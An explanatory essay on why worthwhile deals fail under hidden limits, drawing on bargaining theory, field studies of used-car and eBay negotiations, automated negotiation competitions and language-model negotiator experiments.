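Worthwhile deals can fail even when neither side is refusing offers to discourage worse ones, because each side hides its limits. Suppose a part costs a supplier $40 to make and is worth $60 to a buyer, but neither knows the other's figure. The buyer offers $48, hoping the supplier's costs are low. The supplier asks $52, hoping the buyer is keen. Each decides the other can't offer better terms, and they lose a combined gain of $20, although both would have been happy with $50.

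A deal that fails because each side hides its limits looks the same from outside as one an agent refuses in order to deter exploitation. If an agent loses a fifth of its worthwhile deals, its principal can't conclude that the agent is too tough, or that its toughness deters anyone, without knowing how many deals would have failed anyway.

### Why no bargaining procedure catches every deal

Perhaps the buyer and supplier just used a bad procedure, and a cleverer one would have found the $50 price. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no procedure can do this reliably under the following conditions:

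- One seller and one buyer are bargaining over one indivisible item, and both care only about their average gain.
- Each knows its own value for the item but not the other's. The two values are independent, every value in each side's range is possible, and the ranges overlap, so there may or may not be a worthwhile deal.
- Either side can walk away if it expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider puts in money.

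Under these conditions, no bargaining game has an equilibrium in which the two sides trade exactly when the buyer's value is higher than the seller's.

The proof has to cover every possible game, including ones with hundreds of rounds, and it does so using the revelation principle. Given any equilibrium of any game, a coordinator could privately ask both sides for their values and then play their equilibrium strategies for them. If one side could gain by lying to the coordinator, it could also have gained in the original game by acting as if it had that false value, so the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium. The proof therefore only needs to consider coordinators to whom both sides tell the truth.

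The trouble is that honesty is expensive. Suppose each side's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the coordinator arranges every worthwhile trade. A buyer with value *v* then trades with probability *v*, the chance that the seller's value is lower. This buyer could claim a slightly lower value and get the terms meant for a less eager buyer. To remove the temptation, the coordinator has to let the buyer's expected gain rise with *v* at a rate equal to the probability of trading, which means leaving the buyer with at least

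$$\int_0^v t\,dt = \frac{v^2}{2}$$

But v²/2 is also the entire gain that a trade with this buyer produces on average, so the buyer has to receive all of it, and by the same reasoning so does the seller. Averaged over all values, the gains from trade come to 1/6, but the coordinator owes 1/6 to each side. A platform that guaranteed every worthwhile deal would therefore have to supply the missing 1/6, which is as much as the deals are worth.

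Whether hidden limits block worthwhile deals depends on which values are possible and how many traders there are. If everyone knows that the seller's value is always below 50 and the buyer's is always above it, they can trade at 50 every time. Myerson and Satterthwaite also give an example in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 allows every worthwhile deal, but no longer does if the values in between become even slightly possible. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites a series of results showing that the loss from missed deals disappears as the number of buyers and sellers grows.

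### Small deals fail first

The theorem says that some surplus must go to waste but not how much. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the answer comes from a game that Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983). The buyer and the seller each submit a sealed price. If the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two, and otherwise they don't trade. In equilibrium, a seller with value *s* and a buyer with value *b* submit

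$$\tfrac{2}{3}s+\tfrac{1}{4} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac{2}{3}b+\tfrac{1}{12}$$

The supplier above, whose value is 0.4, asks for about 0.52, and the buyer, whose value is 0.6, offers about 0.48, so they don't trade. With values of 0.3 and 0.7, the supplier asks for 0.45 and the buyer offers 0.55, and they trade at 0.50. In general, they trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4.

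Let *g* be the gain from a possible deal. Under these assumptions a gain of size *g* has density 1 − *g*, so the share of worthwhile deals that fail is

$$\frac{\int_0^{1/4}(1-g)\,dg}{\int_0^1(1-g)\,dg}=\frac{7}{16}\approx 44\%$$

while the share of the surplus that goes with them is

$$\frac{\int_0^{1/4}g(1-g)\,dg}{\int_0^1 g(1-g)\,dg}=\frac{5}{32}\approx 16\%$$

The second figure is so much smaller because the deals that fail were barely worth making. The average failed deal would have gained 0.12, compared with 0.50 for the average completed one. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other game produces larger total gains with these values, so even ideal rules would lose 44 percent of the deals.

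Counting failed deals therefore overstates the harm from hidden limits. Deterrent refusals are different because the acceptance formula doesn't depend on the size of the surplus, so an agent that refuses one deal in six to deter low offers loses about 17 percent of the surplus. That is slightly more than is lost in the sealed-offer game, where almost half of the deals fail.

After a deal fails, the two sides would often like to try again, since their sealed prices were only opening positions. The theorem still applies if they can, and bargainers who expect a second round have less reason to reveal much in the first.

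### Naming one price and sticking to it

A seller can also refuse to bargain and set a fixed price. Suppose the item is worth nothing to the seller, and the only buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A price of *p* sells with probability 1 − *p*, so the seller averages *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at a price of 0.5. At that price, half of the worthwhile trades fail, but only a quarter of the surplus is lost, because the trades that fail are those in which the buyer values the item least.

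The seller turns away a buyer who would have paid 0.4, but only because it can't tell buyers apart. The refusal resembles deterrence, since accepting 0.4 would teach buyers who would pay more to offer 0.4 too. If the seller knew each buyer's limit, it would charge slightly less than that limit and lose no sales.

If the seller's own value *s* is also between 0 and 1, its best price is halfway between *s* and 1, and the same fractions fail. When the seller names the price, it gets a larger share of the total than in the sealed-offer game, but the total is smaller.

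| Who sets the price | Worthwhile deals lost | Seller's share of possible surplus | Buyer's share | Burned surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, by sealed offers | 44% | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| Seller names a final price | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Buyer names a final price | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |

The seller can't do better by starting high and coming down for buyers who refuse, because some buyers who could pay the high price will wait for the lower one. Suppose the seller asks 0.6 and, if refused, tosses a coin to decide whether to offer 0.4 or end the talks. If every buyer who valued the item above 0.6 paid 0.6, the seller would average 0.28, compared with 0.25 from a fixed price. But a buyer who values it at 0.7 gains 0.1 by accepting and an average of 0.15 by waiting for the coin toss. Only buyers who value it at 0.8 or more accept the first price, so the seller averages just 0.20.

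Riley and Zeckhauser (1983), in *Optimal Selling Strategies*, proved that no haggling scheme earns a seller more than quoting each buyer a single take-it-or-leave-it price, provided the seller meets risk-neutral buyers one at a time and can commit to any strategy. Under any scheme, buyers who value the item more must be at least as likely to get it. The seller's profit can be written as a weighted sum of these probabilities, and it is highest when they jump from 0 to 1 at a single value, as they do under a fixed price.

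The right price depends on what the seller loses when a buyer leaves. If a seller has one item, buyers' values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each new buyer costs 0.01 to bring in, the seller should ask about 0.9 while many buyers are still to come and 0.5 when only one is left. At 0.9 it turns away nine buyers in ten, but this wastes little because the item eventually goes to someone who values it highly. A seller with unlimited copies of something that costs nothing to make should charge 0.5 throughout. Selling to one buyer never prevents it from selling to another, so each refusal is a trade lost for good.

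The argument works in reverse for a purchasing agent. It loses little by holding out for a low price when it needs one machine and can ask forty suppliers, but if it needs a different part from each of them, every refusal leaves it without a part.

### When the seller can come back with a lower price

All this relies on the seller being able to commit to its price. If a buyer refuses to pay 0.5, a seller who takes the refusal at face value will assume the item is worth less than 0.5 to that buyer. The seller's best price is then 0.25, and it would rather offer that than lose the sale. But a buyer who values the item at 0.6 and expects this price cut will also refuse 0.5, because waiting raises the gain from 0.1 to 0.35. If the seller can cut its price repeatedly with little delay, buyers will wait until the price is barely above the seller's own value for the item. Economists call this the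 Coase conjecture, after Ronald Coase, who made the argument in 1972.

Under the Coase conjecture, almost every worthwhile deal goes through when the seller can't commit to a price. This wastes less surplus than if the seller could commit, but the seller gets very little of the surplus saved.

Even a seller who can commit should sometimes plan to return to a buyer who refused. Riley and Zeckhauser give an example with two buyers, each of whom values an item at 1/2, 3/4 or 1 with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. If the seller can speak to each buyer only once, it does best by asking the first for 3/4 and then the second for 1/2, which earns 0.69 on average. It can earn 0.73 on average by asking the first for 7/8, then the second for 3/4, and returning to the first with a price of 1/2 if both refuse. A first buyer who values the item at 1 still accepts 7/8, because the second buyer will probably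 take the item before the price drops. Going back is never worthwhile if the seller has an endless supply of buyers and knows the range of their values.

Buyers who dislike risk may also pay more at the start to avoid losing the item, which can make haggling profitable. Riley and Zeckhauser mention in a footnote that the ideal strategy for sellers who can get away with it, such as antique shops, is to claim that prices are fixed and relent when they would otherwise lose the sale. This would be hard to keep secret if software did it for thousands of customers.

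### What human bargainers lose

The uniform example makes the calculation easy, but there's no reason to expect real markets to look like it. Researchers studying real markets also can't see how much each side valued the item, so they have to infer it from the offers people accepted and refused.

In *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, Larsen (2020) studied about 265,000 attempts to sell used cars at six American wholesale auction houses between 2007 and 2010. Each seller set a secret minimum price before the auction. If the bidding stopped below it, the seller and the highest bidder could bargain by phone through the auction house. Larsen estimated buyers' values from the bidding and set bounds on sellers' values from their responses to the auction price, since a seller who accepts $6,000 must value the car at no more than that.

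About 35 percent of these negotiations failed. In 17 to 24 percent of all negotiations, the buyer valued the car more than the seller did but they still didn't trade, so over half of the failed negotiations could have ended in a deal that benefited both sides. For cars sold by dealers, these missed trades cost $422 to $1,139 per negotiation, or 17 to 23 percent of the possible gains. For cars sold by banks, rental companies and other large institutions, the loss was 12 to 20 percent of the possible gains.

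Little of this loss was unavoidable in Myerson and Satterthwaite's sense. Larsen calculated that the best possible procedure, subject to the same hidden information, would have lost only $9 to $59 per negotiation. It would still have missed 3 to 16 percent of trades, but those trades would have produced little gain. The loss would have been small because buyers' and sellers' values didn't overlap much. Most cars were clearly worth more to the highest bidder than to the seller, so there was seldom doubt about whether a worthwhile deal existed.

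The failures also differ from unavoidable ones, which in the sealed-offer game are concentrated among the deals with the smallest surplus. Larsen's figures imply that dealers and their buyers lost 21 to 26 percent of worthwhile deals and 17 to 23 percent of the surplus, so the lost deals were nearly as valuable as the average deal.

Larsen suggests that the alternating-offer format may be wasteful, that traders may have settled into a bad equilibrium, or that the theoretically best mechanism is too complicated for anyone to run. These problems might also go away if both sides knew each other's values, so hidden information may still cause much of the loss, though not in the way the theorem describes. The data also can't rule out that some sellers refused offers to protect their reputations. Buyers had less reason to do this, since sellers generally didn't know who the highest bidder was.

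Whether a deal closed also depended on which auction-house employee relayed the offers. In *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, Larsen, Lu and Zhang found that high performers were 22 percent more likely to close a deal than low performers. The high performers helped the two sides agree faster, rather than pressing them to continue after a standstill.

Larsen also estimates that a buyer who could make one final offer would gain $1,416 to $3,962 per negotiation, up from about $830, but that between 39 and 73 percent of negotiations would then fail.

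Ordinary consumers seem to do worse than car dealers. In *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, Backus, Blake and colleagues (2020) studied over 25 million eBay negotiations and found that 45 percent ended in a deal. Buyers could respond to a listed price with an offer, and each side could make up to three offers. Buyers opened at 61 percent of the listed price on average, and sellers accepted a third of opening offers, rejected 40 percent and countered the rest. People also preferred to split the difference, so an offer halfway between the last two was more likely to succeed than some offers that would have given the other side more money. No standard theory of bargaining predicts this.

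A failure rate of 55 percent doesn't show how many worthwhile deals people missed, because some buyers may have valued the item less than the seller did. To address this, Freyberger and Larsen (2025), in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, used a smaller eBay dataset of 12,012 negotiations over 36 products. For one popular mobile phone, 27.6 percent of negotiations ended in a sale, but they calculated that the buyer valued the phone more than the seller did in at least 50.8 percent. So at least 46 percent of the worthwhile deals failed. The figure was at least 37 percent for the median product and ranged from 18 to 54 percent across products.

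These estimates are minimums, but they depend on assumptions about how people bargain, such as that sellers who value an item more tend to ask for more. If Freyberger and Larsen assumed only that people accept and reject offers sensibly, the data would be consistent with no missed deals. Some sellers had secretly told eBay which offers to accept or decline automatically, and these instructions were consistent with the estimates.

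Sellers who used such automatic limits lost fewer worthwhile deals. This is encouraging for simple bargaining software, although these sellers may have differed from others in other ways. More experienced buyers had more deals fail, but Backus and colleagues found that they also got lower prices. These buyers had probably learned to push harder and accepted losing some deals.

| Setting | Worthwhile deals that fail | Surplus lost |
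|---|---|---|
| Uniform values, best possible rules | 44% | 16% |
| Used cars sold by dealers | 21–26% | 17–23% |
| eBay, median product | at least 37% | no estimate |

If an AI agent only matches the professional buyers it replaces, the company should therefore expect to lose between a fifth and a quarter of its worthwhile deals. An agent that loses 10 percent is doing well, even if it refused a few of those deals deliberately. The used-car figures may make human bargainers look better than they are, though, because an auction had already selected the most eager buyer. Larsen estimates that with a randomly chosen buyer, 39 to 45 percent of the surplus would have been lost.

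Laboratory results are in the same range. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, without knowing what the chips were worth to the others. In the version with three colours, people achieved 59 percent of the possible gains, and GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, achieved 62 percent. Each game had only nine turns, so some of the loss came from running out of time.

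### Could agents prove their limits to each other?

Unlike a human negotiator, a program can reveal a secret to another program and have both programs deleted if the talks fail. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) proposes this for inventors, who have to show a buyer their invention to sell it, even though the buyer may then use it without paying. Both sides send AI agents into secure hardware that nobody can look inside. As *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) explains, the hardware releases the invention and the payment together if the agents reach a deal, and reveals nothing if they don't. Spending caps limit the damage if the agents misjudge the price.

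This removes the fear of revealing a limit, but each side may still gain by lying about it. The secure hardware does the same job as Myerson and Satterthwaite's coordinator, who also received both values in confidence. If a buyer can enter 0.5 when its true value is 0.7, the theorem still applies. The hardware can inspect an invention directly, but a reservation value depends on plans and alternatives that may never have been written down. A supplier could upload genuine invoices to prove its costs but leave out an offer it had just received from another customer.

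Where parties can prove their limits, the practice can spread quickly. If buyers can prove how small their budgets are, a supplier will assume that a buyer who proves nothing has a large budget, which gives that buyer a reason to offer proof too. Once both limits are known, the agent can also put the right numbers into the acceptance formula.

Cryptography is better at proving that a price followed a rule than at proving what an item is worth. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A seller can commit to a hidden pricing rule, then prove that its quoted price came from that rule. This would help it hold firm within one sale, but the seller could still change the rule before the next. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026) finds that verifiable evidence can distinguish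 a pricing agent that is holding back from one that only claims to be, but only within a clearly defined boundary.

More information doesn't always produce more deals. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in small markets with three buyers and three sellers, each submitting one price. When the models knew only how the traders ranked, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 95 percent of the possible gains and Grok 4.7 achieved 97 percent. When they knew everyone's exact values and costs, their shares fell to 64 and 62 percent, because buyers offered less than sellers asked even when a trade would have helped both. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) likewise found that all 13 language models it tested captured less surplus when they had informative cues about their counterpart.

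Traders in those markets could tell whether a deal was worthwhile, but they could also see exactly how much the other side stood to gain, and they asked for too much of it. An intermediary could tell both sides only whether any price would suit them both. Erdogan and colleagues tested this in one-to-one bargaining, with scores that counted both reaching a deal and dividing it evenly. Grok 4.7 scored 0.71 with this limited information and 0.17 with exact figures, but GPT-6 Sol did better with exact figures, scoring 0.83 rather than 0.71, so the best amount to disclose depends on which model is bargaining. The researchers could guarantee that the information was true, whereas a real intermediary would have to ask the two sides for their limits, and a buyer willing to pay up to 0.6 may still claim a limit of 0.5.

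## What do automated negotiation competitions show about tough and yielding agents?

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) has pitted researchers' bargaining programs against each other every year since 2010. It began with 7 participants, and more than 850 people had taken part by 2025, according to *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026). Most entrants follow strategies that their designers wrote or trained for negotiation, unlike the prompted language models in the MIT contest described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025).

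In a typical match, two programs negotiate over several issues at once, such as a salary and the number of days in the office. Each has a private utility function, which scores every possible deal from 0 to 1. On its turn, a program can accept the latest offer, make a counteroffer or walk away. If the programs reach the deadline without a deal, each gets its reservation value, or nothing in contests without reservation values. Every program plays every other, and the organisers rank them mainly by average score.

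The two scores can add up to more than 1, because the sides may care about different things. If a job hunter cares mostly about salary and the employer mostly about office days, one deal might give each of them 0.8. These programs can therefore score well by finding such deals as well as by holding out for a larger share.

### Conceding as the deadline approaches

Many programs lower their demands as time runs out. Sanchez-Anguix, Aydoğan and colleagues (2016), in *Intra-Team Strategies for Teams Negotiating Against Competitor, Matchers, and Conceders*, give the usual formula:

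$$s(t)=1-(1-r)\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here s(t) is the lowest utility the program will accept at time t, r is its reservation value, T is the deadline and β is how fast it concedes. Researchers call a program "Boulware" if β is below 1 and a "conceder" if β is above 1. With a reservation value of 0.5, the demands are:

| Time used | Boulware (β = 0.1) | Linear (β = 1) | Conceder (β = 2) |
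|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 80% | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 90% | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All three programs eventually become willing to accept 0.5, but the Boulware program makes its opponent wait longer. An opponent that knows the concession curve and loses nothing by waiting can hold out until the last moment and get the same terms from any of them. A hardliner, by contrast, never lowers its demand.

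### What toughness earns and what it costs

In *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies*, Renting, Hoos and Jonker (2020) ran 17 programs through 38,080 negotiations, each with a 60-second deadline. They left out reservation values, so both sides got nothing if they failed to agree. The programs are now old, but the results show the drawbacks of toughness unusually clearly. The table lists seven of the programs, ordered by their own scores.

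| Program | Sessions with a deal | Own average | Opponents' average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandomCounterOfferParty | 100% | 0.440 | 0.957 | 1.398 |
| Hardliner | 49.6% | 0.496 | 0.240 | 0.735 |
| Conceder | 96.4% | 0.577 | 0.848 | 1.425 |
| Boulware | 96.8% | 0.662 | 0.786 | 1.448 |
| RandomDance | 99.8% | 0.737 | 0.716 | 1.453 |
| SimpleAgent | 80.1% | 0.756 | 0.437 | 1.194 |
| The researchers' program | 92.2% | 0.795 | 0.566 | 1.361 |

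The hardliner got its best possible outcome whenever it reached a deal, but it reached one in only about half of its sessions. It scored 0.056 more than the program that always reached a deal, while its opponents scored 0.717 less than that program's opponents, a loss almost 13 times as large as the hardliner's gain. The two programs had the lowest scores in the tournament, so both strategies were poor even for the programs using them.

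Some toughness did not reduce the two sides' combined score. The Boulware program scored 0.085 more than the conceder, while its opponents scored 0.062 less than the conceder's opponents, so the total was slightly higher. The Boulware program lowered its demands slowly, but still in time to reach deals about as often as the conceder did.

Toughness does much more damage when it makes deals fail. SimpleAgent scored only 0.019 more than RandomDance, which almost always reached a deal, but SimpleAgent's opponents scored 0.279 less than RandomDance's. SimpleAgent failed to reach a deal in a fifth of its sessions, nearly as often as the used-car dealers and their buyers in Larsen's study missed worthwhile deals.

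A principal who cared only about its own average result would choose the researchers' program, even though it failed to reach a deal 8 percent of the time, but a platform that cared about both sides would choose RandomDance.

The researchers used software to search for the settings that made their program score best against 20 other programs, then tested it on 16 opponents and 28 scenarios that the search hadn't used. With the winning settings, the program put about 96 percent of the weight on its own payoff when making offers, until roughly the last fifth of a second. But in the last 4.5 seconds, it would also accept an offer that only matched the average of the opponent's recent offers.

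This combination of tough offers and a softer acceptance rule works well against opponents that don't know about it. An opponent that knew about it could make terrible offers for most of the minute to lower the average, then offer slightly more at the end. The high score therefore doesn't show that the program would be hard to exploit once suppliers had studied it.

### Conceding only when the other side does

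Dave de Jonge introduced a simpler strategy, MiCRO, in *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains* (2022). The name stands for "Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers". Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa (2025), in *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*, describe how it works:

1. Before the negotiation, MiCRO lists every possible deal from best to worst for itself.
2. On its turn, it counts how many different offers each side has made. If it hasn't made more than its opponent, it proposes the next deal on its list.
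3. If it has made more, it repeats one of its earlier offers, chosen at random.
4. It accepts an offer that is at least as good for it as the worst deal it is currently willing to propose. It never goes below its reservation value.

Suppose two MiCRO programs are dividing 10 in whole numbers. The first asks for 9, and so does the second. The first goes down to 8, the second does the same, and they continue until the first proposes an even split and the second accepts. If the second had kept asking for 9, the first would have gone down to 8 and then stopped conceding, repeating its demands for 9 and 8 until time ran out.

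MiCRO doesn't need to estimate what the opponent wants, or even how much better one deal is than another. It also ignores how much time is left, so the opponent gains nothing by waiting for the deadline.

MiCRO can miss deals against a counterpart that won't move. If head office won't let a supplier offer more than 4, MiCRO lowers its demand to 5 and stays there, so both sides get nothing. An agent using the acceptance formula would take the 4 just under five times in six. MiCRO also counts the other side's offers but doesn't measure how much each one concedes. A supplier that doesn't care which of ten delivery days it gets can make ten new offers without giving anything up, while the agent makes a real concession in reply to each.

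MiCRO came 9th of 19 in the 2022 competition and 2nd of 15 in 2023. Renting (2025), in *Learning in automated negotiation*, found that the strongest 2022 entrant by another measure was a simple strategy that didn't learn from earlier sessions. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues identify this strategy as MiCRO. If everyone used MiCRO, nobody could have scored more by switching to another submitted program. Researchers call this an empirical Nash equilibrium. It is weaker than an ordinary Nash equilibrium because a new program might do better against MiCRO than MiCRO does.

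A program can be in equilibrium with itself and still have a middling average score, because the average includes matches against opponents that concede easily. The best way to win a tournament full of such opponents is to take as much as possible from them, but MiCRO concedes something each time its opponent makes a new offer.

Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues extended MiCRO to three-party negotiations and tested it against winners from 2015, 2017 and 2018. Their version waits to concede again until both of the other programs have matched its concessions. They rejected a version that would concede whenever either of the others did, because two such programs would keep responding to each other's concessions while a stubborn third gave up nothing. The table shows each program's average score against two copies of the same opponent.

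| Program | Against two Agreeables | Against two Atlas3s | Against two MiCROs | Against two PonPokos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Atlas3 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| MiCRO | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| PonPoko | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

PonPoko reached deals less often than any of the other agents. It was the best choice against two Agreeables and the worst against two MiCROs, so how tough an agent should be depends on who it will face.

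Three MiCROs form an equilibrium in these tests, and so do three PonPokos, though PonPoko's advantage over MiCRO in the last column is only 0.0025 and may be noise. If both equilibria are real, companies could get stuck in the worse one, each scoring 0.75 with PonPoko when all could score 0.84 with MiCRO, because none would gain by switching alone. MiCRO scored even lower, at 0.63, when it faced one MiCRO and one PonPoko.

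De Jonge intended MiCRO as a test of the competition's scenarios, and didn't conclude from its success that companies should use it. He argued that the scenarios may be too simple if a program that knows nothing about its opponent can match much more sophisticated ones. The three-party results strengthen that warning. MiCRO had the highest average of the four programs, although its lead over Agreeable may be too small to be meaningful.

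### Cautious factories

ANAC's supply-chain league is closer to what a purchasing agent does. Each program manages a factory, negotiates with several suppliers and customers at once, and tries to make the most profit. It pays penalties if it promises goods it can't deliver.

Cautious programs did well there in 2025. Aydoğan and colleagues report a three-way tie among the new entrants in the version of the game where goods perish each day. One winner, CostAverseAgent, prioritized avoiding losses over making profits. Another, AlmostEqualAgent, was designed to share the gains proportionally and reach deals quickly. In the version where factories can store goods, the winner set its minimum prices using the expected costs of manufacturing and storage. For the second year in a row, the winners relied mainly on rules suited to the game instead of elaborate models of their opponents.

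This is evidence for knowing one's costs, but not for refusing worthwhile deals. Even an agent that accepts anything better than no deal would turn down a price below its costs. The perishable-goods game also allows only a small range of prices, so an agent gains little by being tough on price. The top scores there were almost identical, with AlmostEqualAgent at 1.0892 and CostAverseAgent at 1.0896.

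### Rewarding deception

In 2026, the main league rewarded programs for misleading their opponents. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026) illustrates this with two people dividing fruit. Anna likes cherries best and bananas least, while Bart likes bananas best. If Anna pretends to love bananas too, she can "give them up" in return for the apples and cherries, and Bart will think he got a good deal.

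Program A's score for a deal o with program B was

$$\frac{u_A(o)-r_A}{\max u_A-r_A}+\frac{\tau_A}{\tau_A+\tau_B}$$

The first part measures how much of its possible gain A obtained. In the second part, τ measures from 0 to 1 how accurately each program worked out the other's preferences. If A's accuracy is 0.8 and B's is 0.4, A gets two thirds of a point and B gets one third. A program can therefore raise its score by working out its opponent's preferences more accurately or by making its own harder to work out.

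A supplier could use the same trick on an agent that follows the acceptance formula by pretending that fast delivery is very costly. The agent would then accept the supplier's low offers too often.

The league ended on 20 August 2026. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026) lists ChangAgent first with 5,154 points, AgentNexus_2.0 second with 5,092 and Snake third with 5,020 on its frozen season leaderboard, which is separate from the official final standings. These are combined scores, so they don't show whether the leaders got better deals or were just better at the guessing game. Two programs that failed to agree could still divide the extra point between them, so they lost less by failing than a company that needed the goods would.

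### Would the same agents do well in real purchasing?

An agent's average score in a tournament depends on which other agents enter. When Renting and colleagues reran their 2020 tournament without their own program, RandomDance finished ahead of ShahAgent instead of behind it, though neither agent had changed.

In the 2022 competition, ChargingBoul missed first place by 0.001. Its creator, Shymanski, reports in *ChargingBoul* (2025) that a bug had stopped another entrant from reaching most of its deals. After that entrant's designers fixed the bug, the organisers ran an unofficial repeat and ChargingBoul came first. It came only tenth in a later test against different opponents.

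The organisers' own default program fell further in 2026. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL)* (2026) lists it first in a small test that March, with 5,155 points, ahead of a Boulware program and a linear one. By the end of the season it was last on a leaderboard of about 40, with 1,245. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the organisers may have changed the program, the scenarios or the scoring in between. Still, a program that clearly beats two simple opponents may do badly against a larger field.

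An average score also doesn't show how often a program gets nothing. ANAC's *Tournament 18922 Results* (2026) reports a five-program test in May in which a Boulware program had the highest average, 5,075, but scored zero in at least a quarter of its negotiations. The default program averaged 4,862 and scored at least 2,600 in three quarters of its negotiations. A company that would have to stop production without the parts might sensibly prefer the default program.

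Competitors can also benefit from refusing a deal when the refusal hurts a rival more, but a principal usually can't. ChargingBoul uses opponents' offers in the previous session to classify them as Boulware programs, hardliners or conceders. It concedes as late as a Boulware opponent does, but makes no extra concessions to a hardliner. Shymanski argues that hardliners succeed only by exploiting programs that concede, so failing to agree hurts them more than it hurts ChargingBoul in the tournament. That makes sense when the two are competing for a prize, but a purchasing agent gains nothing from a supplier's loss unless it leads to better offers later.

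Most tournaments leave out those later offers. In its first three years, ANAC didn't let programs remember earlier sessions. It allowed this in 2013 but kept opponents anonymous. In 2017 and 2018, programs could learn only over six repeats of one scenario with the same opponent, and the 2026 rules again banned storing anything between negotiations. A program can't build a reputation under these conditions, so refusing an offer helps only if the opponent makes a better one before the deadline.

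As a result, the scores understate the value of refusing low offers from a responsive counterpart, because the benefit would come in later deals. They also overstate what a tough program can take from conceders, because the conceders keep conceding throughout the tournament, whereas companies that kept getting bad terms would eventually replace their software.

The 2022 competition was closer to real purchasing because each pair of programs met 50 times in a row and knew each other's names. Of the 19 entrants, 11 used what they had learned from earlier meetings, and Renting found that these did better on average than the rest. But MiCRO was still the empirical equilibrium, so learning seems to have helped mainly because many opponents had weaknesses to find. In *Evaluating practical negotiating agents*, Baarslag and colleagues (2013) similarly found that the most adaptive strategies in the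 2011 competition were robust across different opponents.

Designers can also adapt from one year to the next, because ANAC publishes the entrants' code. From 2020, every finalist in the supply-chain league could beat the previous year's winner. In 2025, however, CautiousOneShotAgent, the 2024 winner of the perishable-goods game, still had the highest score, even though rivals had had a year to study it. On the 2026 season leaderboards (ANAC, 2026), two of the programs that tied in 2025 were within 1.5 percent of the new leader, while the 2025 winner of the game with storage fell to tenth, 7 percent behind. The newcomers may have become better at planning production, so these results don't show how well the old programs would resist a supplier that tried to exploit them.

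## How do language-model negotiators trade deals against terms?

Unlike most ANAC programs, a language model has tendencies from its general training, and its principal steers it with written instructions. *Advancing AI Negotiations* reports an MIT competition in which 253 entrants each wrote a prompt for a negotiating agent. The organisers paired every agent with every other, for about 120,000 negotiations. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so they differed only in their prompts. They bargained over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The contract and the job involved several issues, so a good agent could increase the total gain as well as its own share.

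### Warm agents and dominant agents

The researchers had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, score the prompts from 0 to 100 for warmth, then compared the agents' warmth and dominance with their results. Warm agents were significantly more likely to reach a deal but claimed less per deal. In the rental and job negotiations, the extra deals more than made up for the worse terms. Dominant agents claimed more per deal. Walsh adds in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that aggressive agents were more likely to deadlock.

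The best overall entry, NegoMate, prepared for every negotiation by analysing its objectives, weighing each issue and deciding when it would walk away, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). "The Art of the Deal", whose prompt called for ruthless tactics and dismissed fairness, did much worse. Other agents walked away from it so often that it struggled to claim value. "Therapist 2.0" was just as self-interested but friendlier. Its prompt told it to build rapport and then use what it learned to get better terms, and it did well at both reaching deals and claiming value.

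A friendly manner and generous terms are therefore separate choices. A purchasing agent can politely refuse an offer of 4 out of 10, and the supplier still loses the other 6.

These results are correlations, and entrants who thought about their counterparts' feelings may have written better prompts in other ways. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however badly the other behaves.

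### When do tough offers lose deals?

A negotiator risks little by asking for a lot if a rejection only means trying again. In the chip-trading game that Qian and colleagues ran with 216 people, each player made three proposals, so a player whose offer was rejected lost only that turn. The researchers gave the same starting positions to two language models from May 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and to "Bayesian" agents, which were purpose-built programs that estimated how much the other players valued each colour and then proposed the trade with the highest expected gain.

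The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they gave, and the other players often rejected their proposals. They still achieved the largest share of the possible gains, 74 to 80 percent depending on the version of the game. People and GPT-4o achieved 54 to 69 percent, and Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42 to 45 percent. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one. Other copies of the same model usually accepted these offers, but GPT-4o often traded away chips early when it could have gotten better terms for them later.

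This is weak evidence for toughness in general, because the researchers never mixed the groups. Bayesian agents played only with each other, and they accept any trade that leaves them better off, so none refused a gain to punish a greedy offer. A rejection meant that the proposer had misjudged what a colour was worth to someone, and all the agents used it to improve their estimates. The scores are also group totals, so they don't show what a tough agent would take from a soft one.

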